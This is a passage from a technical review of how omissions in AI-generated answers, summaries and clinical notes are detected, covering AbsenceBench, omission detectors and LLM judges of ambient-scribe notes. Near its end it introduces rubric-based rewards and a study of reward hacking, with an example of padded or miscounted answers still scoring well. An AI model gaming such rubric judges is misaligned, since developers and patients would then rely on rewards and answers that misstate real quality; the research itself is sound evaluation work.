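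Wanner and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that flags an answer if any vital nugget is missing. On single-answer questions, it flagged 68% of the altered answers but also 54% of the originals. On open-ended questions, the figures were 91% and 87%, because the average list had about ten vital nuggets and few answers covered them all. Some of the originals may have had real gaps, but the rule flagged so many open-ended answers that it is of little use for finding the ones that lost something essential.

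### Who decides what is important

Which facts matter is fairly obvious when a question has one right answer. But Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more in a biography than their birthplace or accomplishments. In their study, GPT-4o wrote the answers, chose what to remove and decided which nuggets were vital. The test therefore partly measures whether GPT-4o's choices were consistent, and a reader with other priorities might have noticed a different omission.

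The ratings in *Beyond Precision* also come from a model, and Jafari and colleagues don't compare them with anyone's judgment of what an answer needs. The two ratings overlap, since the model rates how directly a fact helps answer the question (relevance) and then how important it is for answering the question (salience). A fact may get a high importance mainly because the model answered nearly the same question twice.

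GAMUT relies more on people, since its annotators could move a check to another tier. The researchers chose the weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but these hardly affect the ranking. If the scores are recalculated from the published tier averages with equal weights, only two neighbouring pairs of models change places, one of them GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL 235B. The weights matter much more for a single answer. With equal weights, an answer that covers all the essentials and nothing else would fall from 0.60 to 0.33.

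It is harder to check whether facts are in the right tiers, because each rubric has only one set of tiers. Someone with a food allergy who asks about a dish needs to know every ingredient, including those a cook would treat as optional. Wanner and colleagues leave open where the weights should come from and expect the answer to depend on users' preferences and the kind of question. They mention a 2006 proposal by Lin and Demner-Fushman to grade each nugget by combining several assessors' ratings, much as the Pyramid method counts how many writers include a fact. Doing this for GAMUT would at least show which checks people agree are essential and which depend on who is asking.

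## Asking a model what is missing: AbsenceBench and automatic detectors

Many of the measures described so far rely on a language model to notice that a text lacks something. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested that ability in about its simplest form. Models were given an original document and a copy with some lines deleted, and had to identify the missing lines. They didn't have to judge importance or recognize a paraphrase, and a short program could do the task by comparing the two versions line by line.

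### Finding deleted lines

The benchmark has 4,302 items of three kinds:

- Poems of 100 to 1,000 lines. The prompt presents the copy as a student's attempt to recite the poem from memory.
- Sequences of numbers in rising, falling or random order, with one number per line.
- Code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Each one lists the lines that somebody proposes to add to a program or remove from it.

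Each copy lacks about a tenth of the original's lines, and the original and copy together average 5,000 tokens. A model gets credit for a missing line only if it reproduces the line exactly.

Tests of whether models can find a fact in a long text often use recall. Fu and colleagues rejected it for a reason familiar from TREC: a model could get a perfect score by copying out the whole original. For a 100-line poem with 10 lines missing, that answer has a recall of 10/10 but a precision of only 10/100, so its F1 is 0.18. They therefore used F1, shown here as a percentage for some of the 14 models:

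| Model | Average | Poems | Code changes | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 87.3 | 30.9 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 72.7 | 40.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 66.9 | 73.5 | 35.7 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 36.2 | 57.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 32.8 | 29.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 30.2 | 31.3 | 45.0 |
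| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 4.9 | 17.3 | 21.9 |

The best average score on AbsenceBench was 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on code changes. On the poems, Mixtral scored lower than it would have by copying out every line.

Reasoning before answering raised Gemini's average from 63.6% to 71.2% and Claude's from 66.9% to 69.6%. It also added about 8,000 tokens per item, which is longer than the average item. Fu and colleagues suspect the models were reconstructing the document as they reasoned.

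In a further test on three models, scores tended to be lower when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can recite a run of consecutive missing lines fairly easily, while scattered gaps keep interrupting it. The scoring may also contribute, because listing too many lines lowers F1 more when omissions are rare. Copying out the whole document gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the lines are missing, but only 0.18 when a tenth are. Detectors that check nearly complete texts work under this harder condition.

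### Why a gap may be hard to find

Fu and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which three models had to find lines added to a document. F1 was about 99.5% for each of them on poems and between 86% and 97% on code changes. On average, the same models scored 56.9 percentage points lower when they had to find deleted lines.

The comparison was not quite fair, because the added lines were about Harry Potter and the models were told this in the prompt. Such lines are conspicuous in a poem and even more so in computer code. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used additions that suited the text, such as invented clauses in contracts and invented code in code changes. Among the newer models they tested, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku found nearly all the lines added to code changes but were still far from perfect at finding deleted lines. The odd subject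 matter therefore doesn't explain most of the gap between finding additions and finding deletions.

Fu and colleagues propose that the cause is attention, the mechanism that language models use to draw on earlier text. For each token it processes, a model computes a "query", compares it with a "key" for each earlier token, and takes information mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. The model can attend to an added line because the line's tokens have keys, but a deleted line leaves no tokens in the copy to attend to.

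To test this, AbsenceBench marked each gap with the words "missing line". The average score of three models rose from 47.5% to 65.8%. A row of underscores helped less. Across both markers, the average relative gain was 35.7%.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a marker shows the model how many gaps there are and where, which would make the task easier under almost any explanation. The models also made many mistakes even with the markers. GPT-4.1 mini scored only 50.4% on poems, about half its score for finding added lines.

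The order of the two documents is another possible explanation. A deleted line still has keys in the original, but the model receives the original before the copy. Most language models process text from left to right, so when a model reaches an added line in the copy, it can look back at the original for a match, but when it reaches a deleted line in the original, it has not yet seen the copy. Showing the copy first would help to separate this explanation from the one about gaps.

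Other results suggest that attention doesn't make the task impossible:

- Attention can register that a particular word is absent. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes an internal feature that switches off when the word "twitter" appears, because that word draws attention away from the one that activates the feature. The feature's activity therefore carries information about the word's absence.
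- Training may help a good deal. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 12 tasks that need only a fixed number of passes through a text. One was finding deleted passages. The average score across the 12 tasks was 0.91 for texts of 2,000 tokens and 0.79 for 32,000, though an average can hide a poor result on one task.
- Part of the difficulty with code has nothing to do with gaps. Tong and colleagues found that inserting a few spaces inside words and names improved all three models' detection of deleted code, probably by breaking up long strings of characters.

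Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't use the markers, because placing them requires knowing where the omissions are. For clinical notes, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* instead tests a separate check for each fact.

### Newer models and parts missing from photographs

In June 2026, the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed the original 14 models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place at 71.2%. Models have improved so much since those 14 were tested that this is probably no longer the best achievable score. Tong and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did best in most of their tests. Reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 find lines deleted from contracts, but it didn't help Gemini 3.0 Flash in most cases.

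More recent evidence comes from images. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, edited photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. They made 452 such images and asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. The models also answered the question for the unedited photographs. In a further test, they gave each model its first answer and a report that an object detector had not found the part, then asked it to reconsider. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the models:

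| | Unedited photographs | Edited photographs | Edited, after the detector's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 62.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 45.1% | 75.0% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 57.7% |
| People | 100.0% | 97.6% | not tested |

All nine models got the same 73 edited images wrong. The human score is somewhat inflated, because Luo and colleagues re-edited any image that at least two of their three annotators misjudged. Several of the models are the faster, cheaper versions in their families, so the best models of 2026 might do better.

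Models seem to go wrong here because they rely on what such an object normally has. Unlike in AbsenceBench, they are told which part to look for and never see the original, so they don't have to compare two versions or search for a gap. When Luo and colleagues asked five models to list every part they could see, without naming any in the prompt, the removed part still appeared in 20% to 49% of the lists. A judge that checks a text for an expected fact might make a similar mistake, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

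Some information about what is missing may reach the model without affecting its answer. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal state of an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to separate edited photographs from unedited ones. The classifier's AUROC was 0.89 to 0.94 at most depths in the model, compared with 0.82 for the model's own immediate answer. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random edited image above a random unedited one, so guessing scores 0.5. However, the classifier may have detected traces of the editing software instead of the missing part.

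### Three detectors for free text

An answer or summary rewords and reorders its source, so comparing the two line by line no longer works. Singhal and colleagues treat reordering alone as a harder problem. If the passages of two documents are in different orders, a program may have to compare every passage in one with every passage in the other, and the work then grows with the square of the length.

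Dejl and colleagues compared three ways of detecting omissions in such texts. Each detector receives a question, some background texts and an answer, and sorts the relevant facts in the background texts into covered and missing:

1. The entailment detector splits all the texts into small statements and drops those that aren't relevant to the question. A language model then judges, pair by pair, whether one statement follows from another. A background statement is covered if it follows from something in the answer. Dušek and Kasner's slot check works in a similar way, but there the input already lists the facts.
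2. The question-and-answer detector writes questions about the texts and answers each one separately from the background texts and from the answer under test. It then compares the replies. If a background text supports a reply that the tested answer doesn't, that information is missing.
3. The direct prompt skips these steps and simply has a language model write the two lists.

In one example, the question is whether Microsoft Office 2013 works on Windows Server 2022. According to one background text, it doesn't, and Microsoft has ended support. According to the other, it does. The answer being tested is "yes". The direct prompt produced a list of one covered fact and two missing ones, for a score of 1/3. The question-and-answer detector also found that the answer left out the opposing view, but it counted facts about Windows 11 as missing, although Windows 11 was not part of the question.

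The entailment detector needs by far the most comparisons. With 10 statements in the answer and 40 in the background texts, it makes 2 × 10 × 40 + 40 × 39 = 2,360 judgments. It judges each pair of statements without their context, which leads to mistakes. The question-and-answer detector needs fewer comparisons because it compares only replies to the same question.

Dejl and colleagues tested each detector with five open models on two datasets. WikiContradict has 1,200 answers to questions on which two Wikipedia passages disagree. People had labelled each answer according to whether it used information from neither passage, one or both. A detector's score was correct if it was exactly 0 for neither, between 0 and 1 for one, and exactly 1 for both. For ConflictBank, Dejl and colleagues used 500 examples in which one artificial text supports a true fact and three support a false alternative,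 and checked whether the scores had the expected values and order.

The entailment detector did worst with every model on both datasets. The direct prompt beat the question-and-answer detector on WikiContradict with four of the five models, and the difference with the fifth was not statistically significant. On ConflictBank, the question-and-answer detector was better with three models and the direct prompt with one. The direct prompt with Llama 4 did best overall and was right 85% of the time on average. The best question-and-answer result was 81%, with gpt-oss-20b.

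An evaluator who can't test several models first might still prefer the question-and-answer detector. Its average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points across the five models, compared with 4.4 for the direct prompt. It also records how each reply relates to the others, so a person can trace why it counted a fact as missing, while the direct prompt returns only two lists.

Dejl and colleagues checked the lists for 50 WikiContradict examples without knowing which detector had produced them. They found no errors in 88% of the outputs from the direct prompt, 66% from the question-and-answer detector and 48% from the entailment detector. The entailment detector often put facts in the wrong list, while the question-and-answer detector more often missed facts or repeated them. This check used the dataset on which the direct prompt did best, so the prompt's lead might be smaller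 on longer texts.

### Why Llama 4 did well on one test and badly on the other

The success of the direct prompt seems to contradict AbsenceBench, where models were poor at listing what was missing. The choice of model doesn't explain the contrast, because Llama 4 Maverick averaged only 40.2% on AbsenceBench but produced the best results for Dejl and colleagues. The explanation must lie in how the tasks differ, and there are several possibilities.

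One difference is the length of the text. Dejl and colleagues first had a model summarize only what was relevant to the question in the background texts, which left little to search. A poem in AbsenceBench can have a thousand lines, any of which may be missing, and models did worse on longer poems. The direct prompt also did relatively worse on ConflictBank, where Dejl and colleagues found that it sometimes had trouble extracting facts from long texts.

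The model is also instructed to list only the missing lines in AbsenceBench, whereas the direct prompt has it list covered facts as well. This encourages it to go through the source and check the answer for each fact instead of searching for gaps, which would fit Efimov-Zhang and colleagues' finding that models identify omissions well when they have a list of the required facts. Testing a version of the prompt that covers only missing facts would show how much this difference matters.

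The scoring was also more lenient. For an answer that used one of the two passages, any score between 0 and 1 counted as correct. In the Office example, the direct prompt would have passed even if it had listed only one of the two missing facts, while AbsenceBench would have recorded a recall of 0.50. But lenient scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the manual check was strict and still found no errors in 88% of the outputs.

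The direct prompt therefore seems suited to a short source and a narrow question. Neither study shows that it can find a few missing details in a long report.

### Detecting omissions from probabilities

A fourth kind of detector changes the source and measures how the probability of the output changes, instead of asking a model for a verdict. Vamvas and Sennrich used this idea for translation in 2022. If deleting a phrase from the source makes the translation more probable, the translation probably left that phrase out.

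Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, apply a similar test to summaries. Their method checks one chosen fact at a time:

1. A language model calculates how probable each token of the summary is, given the original source. The method averages the logarithms of these probabilities.
2. The method replaces the fact in the source with a different one of the same type. For example, "nearly three quarters of primary schools" becomes "nearly two thirds".
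3. The model scores the same summary again, given the altered source.
4. The method subtracts the second average from the first. A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact, and a small drop suggests an omission.

Suppose one summary gives the figure "three quarters" and another says only "a large share". The first summary's average might fall by 0.15, from −1.80 to −1.95, because its figure no longer matches the source. The second summary's average might fall by only 0.02, from −1.90 to −1.92, which suggests that it is more likely to have omitted the figure. The method can average the drops from up to three replacements so that the result depends less on any one of them.

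Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries that were identical except that one left out the chosen fact or stated it more vaguely. With several replacements, AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83 for four open models. The best of the other methods, a small entailment model that was also given the fact to check, scored 0.64. Asking Qwen2.5-14B eight times whether the summary had an omission scored 0.55, barely better than guessing. That question is hard to answer because every summary omits something. The comparison included no leading language model, so it doesn't show that probabilities work better than a strong judge.

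With a single replacement, AUROC was 0.71 to 0.78. It fell to about 0.54 when the researchers used replacements meant for other examples, which suggests the method responds to the chosen fact. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it, while deleting an unrelated passage had almost no effect.

But the method also responds to wording. Replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in a source barely changes its meaning, but it can make a summary that contains "simple" less probable. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of such paraphrases, AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. Much of the original signal may therefore come from shared words, and the method could flag a paraphrased fact as missing. The test set also has only 80 pairs, 12 of which had construction faults, although removing those 12 hardly changed the results.

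The method needs token probabilities, which not every commercial model provides. It also can't determine which facts a summary should contain, so someone has to choose them first. For hospital records, *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) automates that choice by training a model to predict which sentences clinicians would include.

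## Finding missing facts in AI-written clinical notes

An ambient scribe is a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician then signs. Fox, Markham and colleagues report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026) that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three published audits of such notes. In a companion study, they ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and confirmed at least one failure in 31% of the 565 notes. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication.

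The usual automatic check is a judge that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges detect omissions. Fox works at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and one of the judges in the study comes from Composo's production system. The team also designed the method the study recommends. It has released its prompts and nearly all of the judges' verdicts, so others can check the results.

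### Why clinicians' notes failed as an answer key

Two public collections pair consultations with clinicians' notes, and researchers usually score a generated note against the clinician's. Fox and colleagues had a language model compare 98 of the clinicians' notes with the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one discrepancy that could change how a reader understands or treats the patient, and the average was 10.7 per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one. Missing facts were the most common kind. Other notes recorded a doctor's guess as a definite diagnosis, as when the doctor had said "i think you've got a little contusion".

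The figure of 100% is partly due to the auditor's strictness, and the British notes are meant to be brief, so clinicians may have left out some of these facts on purpose. But even if half of the discrepancies were false alarms, the average note would still have three to five. An evaluator who used these notes as an answer key would miss any fact that both the scribe and the clinician left out, and might penalize the scribe where it was right and the clinician was wrong.

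The researchers built their answer key from the transcripts instead:

1. A model that saw no notes listed the facts in each transcript, with a supporting quotation for each.
2. Three further checks by models looked for unsupported facts, errors of importance, and content that could not have come from the transcript.
3. Another model separated core facts, without which a clinician would consider the note deficient, from background.
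4. A model corrected the clinician's note against the list, which produced the "clean" note.
5. The researchers made a flawed copy of the clean note by removing one fact, or by adding or altering one.

The researchers tested the extraction on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had already listed. It is less certain that the clean notes are clean, since 17 of the 98 corrected notes still failed the strictest check.

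The researchers also wanted to grade each fact by severity. Without written guidance, two models from the same family barely agreed beyond chance on which facts were critical, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers then wrote a rubric that calls a fact critical if getting it wrong could change what the next clinician does or remove a safeguard, such as an allergy warning. A fact is supporting if its loss only weakens the record, and peripheral if its loss has no plausible consequence. With the rubric, kappa rose to 0.66, although the second comparison also used different models and facts. An independent clinician later graded 12 findings from the companion study, matching the rubric grades on nine and differing by one grade on the other three.

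### Why a fact stated twice is hard to remove

Clinical notes repeat some facts. A doctor may record a tender abdomen under "Examination" and mention it again when explaining the diagnosis, so deleting the first mention doesn't remove the fact from the note. Of the 1,791 facts that Fox and colleagues located in the clean notes, 32% appeared in more than one place.

Of 126 attempts to delete every mention of a fact from a note, 55 failed, usually because some trace of the fact survived or the note no longer read naturally. Some of the failures occurred because the target bundled several facts, such as a patient's entire surgical and medical history.

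The researchers therefore included partial removals as a separate category. The full benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, 298 with an omission and 202 with an added or altered fact. The main test uses 495 of these pairs, including 293 with an omission. In 150 of those 293, the fact is missing entirely. In 86, part of the statement remains, and in 57, the note still states the fact elsewhere.

### Eight judges and the clean twin

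The eight judge designs cover every combination of three two-way choices. The judge either checks only whether the transcript supports the note, or also checks whether anything important is missing. It either answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10. It runs either once, or eight times with the answers combined.

Each design scored both notes in a pair. The paired score is the share of pairs in which the flawed note got the lower score, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.50. The eight designs' paired scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The omission scores were low in large part because the judges often gave both notes the same score. One design gave the flawed note a lower score in 27% of the omission pairs and the same score in 63%, for a paired score of 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585.

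A clinic has no clean version of the same note for comparison, so the judge must decide whether to flag each note on its own. Fox and colleagues call a judge usable if its false-alarm rate is at most 10% and it flags flawed notes more often than chance would explain. None of the eight judge designs met that standard for omissions. Two flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean notes. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean notes.

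This result applies to one GPT-family judge, which had no budget for reasoning before it answered. With a Gemini judge and the same prompt, one design flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and 2% of clean notes, which does meet the standard. Paired scores were still higher for added or altered content (0.96) than for omissions (0.68). This gap fits AbsenceBench's explanation that missing text gives a model nothing to attend to, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

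### Remedies that didn't work

Three changes each raised the paired score for omissions by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average: asking the judge about completeness, using a score, and asking eight times. None made the judge usable on single notes, because it flagged either more or less of everything.

Rewording the prompt worked slightly better. The original prompt for Composo's production judge included the instruction "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that instruction lowered the share of notes with omissions that the judge flagged from 16.4% to 13.1%. Replacing it with an instruction to report important omissions raised the share to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% for all three versions, so even the best version fell short of the researchers' standard.

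They also tried GEPA, a program that has a model read a judge's mistakes and rewrite the judge's prompt. In one search, the winning prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 others. An earlier search produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check them one by one. This prompt also failed at first, flagging 23% of notes with omissions and 22% of clean notes. But the judge was limited to a short answer with no prior reasoning, so it had no room to write the list.

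### Listing the facts and checking each one

The two methods that worked both break the search for missing facts into a series of checks. One uses the same GEPA prompt with a large reasoning budget. The judge lists the facts, looks for each in the note and gives a score out of 10. A score below 10 flags the note, and the majority of three runs decides the result.

The other is a pipeline of separate steps. One model lists the facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes duplicates and unsupported facts and grades the rest by severity, which leaves about 38. The judge then decides whether each fact is in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The table compares both methods with simpler ones:

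| Method | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Composo's production judge | 0.89 | 0.52 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Naive fact list | 0.71 | 0.81 | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| GEPA prompt with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

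Listing the facts isn't enough, because a good note leaves many of them out. The naive list contains about 62 facts per consultation, with no check on their importance, and flags any note that doesn't fully cover all of them. Even if a good note had only a 7% chance of leaving out each fact, independently of the others, 99% of good notes would lack at least one. The pipeline showed the same weakness when Fox and colleagues loosened its rule so that missing supporting facts also triggered a flag. It caught 59% of the notes with omissions but flagged 36% of the clean ones.

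Averaging doesn't solve the problem either, because one missing fact in 38 lowers coverage by less than three percentage points. Coverage averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with omissions. In a subset of 131 notes with omissions, a coverage threshold detected 7.6% of them at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The rule about critical facts, applied to the same verdicts, detected 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

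A further experiment separated the effect of the list from the effect of the individual verdicts. A plain judge had a paired score of 0.57 on the omissions in this subset. With the pipeline's list, but still giving a single score, the judge reached 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, with a verdict on each fact, reached 0.79. The list accounts for 0.06 of the 0.22 improvement. More reasoning also helped the plain judge, which reached 0.67 without a list.

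The GEPA prompt finds more of the flawed notes than the pipeline does and costs about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents. However, its flag is only a number, while the pipeline can identify what the note lacks, such as the patient's allergy to clindamycin. The pipeline is poor at detecting invented content because such content doesn't lower coverage, so a clinic would need a second judge for that.

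The researchers chose both rules after seeing some of the results, so the rules are somewhat tailored to the benchmark. The pipeline also resembles the process that created the answer key, and both used the same model to extract facts. This resemblance probably doesn't explain the pipeline's success, because the naive list had a similar paired score despite using different prompts and a different extraction model.

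### Checks by a physician

Fox, a physician who had designed the study, examined ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judge designs disagreed. Fox didn't know which method had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time. A reviewer from outside the study would have been more convincing. Because the review covered only disagreements, it can't show how often both methods missed the same omission.

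The pipeline did less well in another check, in which Fox graded ten of the facts that had led it to flag a note as lacking something critical. Working blind, Fox rated only one critical at first, and six after a second look with more context. All ten were clinically relevant, but a clinic that treated every flag as urgent would often overreact.

### Notes from commercial scribes

The benchmark's notes have one planted error each. To see how the methods handle real errors, Fox and colleagues ran them on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes. A panel of models had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and found nothing wrong in the other 174. The judges kept the thresholds from the benchmark:

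| Method | Benchmark notes with an omission flagged | Clean benchmark notes flagged | Scribe notes with an omission flagged | Cleared scribe notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| GEPA prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both new methods caught about twice as many flawed notes as before, but their false-alarm rates rose seven- to eightfold. The likely reason is that real notes are less complete throughout. The pipeline flagged an average of 2.0 facts as missing from each scribe note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions, because the share of notes with something to report ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the panel's standard.

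After the researchers reset its threshold on the scribe notes, the GEPA prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the cleared ones. It still did better than the best plain judge, but by much less than on the benchmark. The researchers didn't reset the pipeline's rule, so they haven't shown that any setting of it meets their 10% limit on real notes. Still, the pipeline flagged 45 notes with confirmed omissions, and for 34 of them the flag named the fact that the panel had found missing, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

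### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Neither method could detect an omission when the note stated the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The GEPA prompt flagged four (7%), about as often as it flagged clean notes.

Fox and colleagues built 61 pairs in which the note still contains the fact, and a judge is arguably right not to flag those notes. In 55 of the pairs, though, the fact appears under a different heading. A doctor who reads only the examination section would find nothing abnormal there, even though the reasoning further down relies on the abnormal finding. In 37 of the pairs, the fact is in the assessment or plan, where someone reading the whole note could find it. These cases therefore matter less than a complete omission, and pooling them with the others lowers the overall detection rates. The researchers suggest checking coverage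 section by section but haven't tested it.

### How well people find omissions

The study did not include human reviewers. For comparison, Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors, whereas the judges were particularly weak at catching omissions.

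The detection rates are similar to those of the two methods above, but the comparison is rough because the task and the texts differed. The physicians also reviewed the messages without the source document. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source document found 50% of the omissions.

General impressions of a note's quality are probably a poor guide to whether facts are missing. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that AI-written notes score well for organization and thoroughness on standard rating scales. It also warns that omissions can be serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

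### Other ways to decide which facts matter

The pipeline avoids constant false alarms by ignoring all but the critical facts, so its results depend heavily on how it grades each fact's importance. Three other detectors handle importance differently.

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, estimate importance from a simulated diagnosis. GPT-4 lists the facts in a conversation between a patient and a clinician, checks which ones a summary leaves out, and proposes up to ten possible diagnoses. Each omitted fact then gets a penalty of 1 if it is critical to the diagnosis, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise. In one example, a summary for a tired and dizzy woman omits five facts:

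| Omitted fact | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Her haemoglobin is low | 1.0 |
| Her heart function is slightly reduced | 0.5 |
| She has no shortness of breath | 0.1 |
| She travelled to Vermont | 0.1 |
| She ate two cheeseburgers on the trip | 0.1 |

The total is 1.8. The trip to Vermont would matter much more if a doctor suspected Lyme disease, so the method also scores each fact's uniqueness. If four facts suggest inflammation, each has a uniqueness score of 1/4, because a doctor could still recognize the inflammation if one were missing. A fact that is the only evidence of its kind scores 1. The penalty for omitting a fact is the higher of its importance and uniqueness scores.

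Three doctors reviewed 330 of GPT-4's decisions. They agreed with 80% of its judgments about whether a fact was missing and 89% of those about importance. They saw some of GPT-4's answers before giving their own, which may have raised these figures. For summaries written by GPT-4, the penalties had no significant correlation with ROUGE. Schumacher and colleagues take this as evidence that omissions need their own metric. But they calculated ROUGE against the clinicians' notes in the American collection. Fox and colleagues later found about seven material discrepancies per note in that collection, so part of the disagreement between ROUGE and the penalties could come from the reference notes.

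*Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) introduces EmbedKDECheck, which is designed to run without a large language model. It uses small, older language tools to represent the source and the summary as sets of numbers, then looks for parts of the source with no close match in the summary. Oukelmoun and colleagues tested it on French texts that medical experts had validated, and describe its performance as satisfactory compared with methods that use GPT. The method takes little compute, but it doesn't estimate importance, so it could give a missing allergy the same weight as a missing remark about the weather.

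OmitEHR, which Lin and colleagues published in 2026, learns which information is important from summaries that clinicians have written. It checks generated summaries of hospital stays, whose records average nearly 600 sentences. The researchers had GPT-5-mini label each sentence in the records of 5,000 admissions by whether the clinician's own summary reflected it. They used these labels to train a small model that ranks the sentences of a new record by how likely a clinician is to include them. A language model then checks the top 100 against the generated summary and reports those that are missing.

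Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries, along with ten from a version in which GPT-5-mini judged importance. They didn't know which method had produced which candidate. At least one clinician confirmed 56% of OmitEHR's candidates as meaningful omissions, compared with 33% of the other version's. Both clinicians confirmed 28% of OmitEHR's candidates and 7% of the other version's. A check with OmitEHR took under 20 seconds and cost 3 to 13 cents, about a sixth the cost of having a language model score every sentence.

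The clinicians saw only candidate omissions, each with an explanation written by a language model. No unimportant or already covered facts were deliberately mixed in, so we can't tell how readily the clinicians would have confirmed anything they were shown. The absolute rates may therefore be too high, though this doesn't undermine the comparison between the two methods, which were tested under the same conditions.

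OmitEHR can also miss the kinds of facts that clinicians routinely leave out, because the model learns to rank them low. The discrepancies that Fox and colleagues examined in clinicians' notes suggest that this is a real risk. On average, the 100 top-ranked sentences included only 52% of the sentences reflected in the clinicians' summaries, though some of the other 48% may repeat the same facts. The review measured how many of OmitEHR's reports were right, but clinicians would have to read the complete records to find out how many omissions it missed.

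## Training a model on coverage rubrics

A completeness score can also be used to train a model. Ananthram and colleagues, for example, used PoSh as the reward in reinforcement learning. In mathematics and coding, a program can often set the reward by checking the final result. A program can't check the answer to a parent's question about a feverish baby in this way, so developers increasingly use a rubric for such questions. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the weighted result is the reward.

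Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as:

- reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose the rubric for the feverish baby has three criteria:

1. The answer advises urgent care for a baby under three months (weight 5).
2. It lists at least three signs of dehydration (weight 3).
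3. It recommends aspirin, which is undesirable (weight 2).

The first two criteria reward including something, and the third rewards leaving something out. An answer that advises urgent care, names one sign of dehydration and doesn't mention aspirin earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.70. With two more signs, it would earn 1.00. The original answer would also earn 1.00 if the judge wrongly counted its one sign as three. Adding a page about thermometers or a wrong dose of paracetamol would leave the reward at 0.70, because no criterion covers either.

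### The case for rubrics

Rubrics became popular as rewards because they worked better than the alternatives in early tests. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, based on a reference answer. They then trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on the resulting rewards. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's overall grade. The advantage was much smaller when that judge could also see the reference answer.

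On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain over the plain overall grade was up to 7%. This smaller gain is in some ways better evidence, because writing a longer answer doesn't earn extra points on a multiple-choice question.

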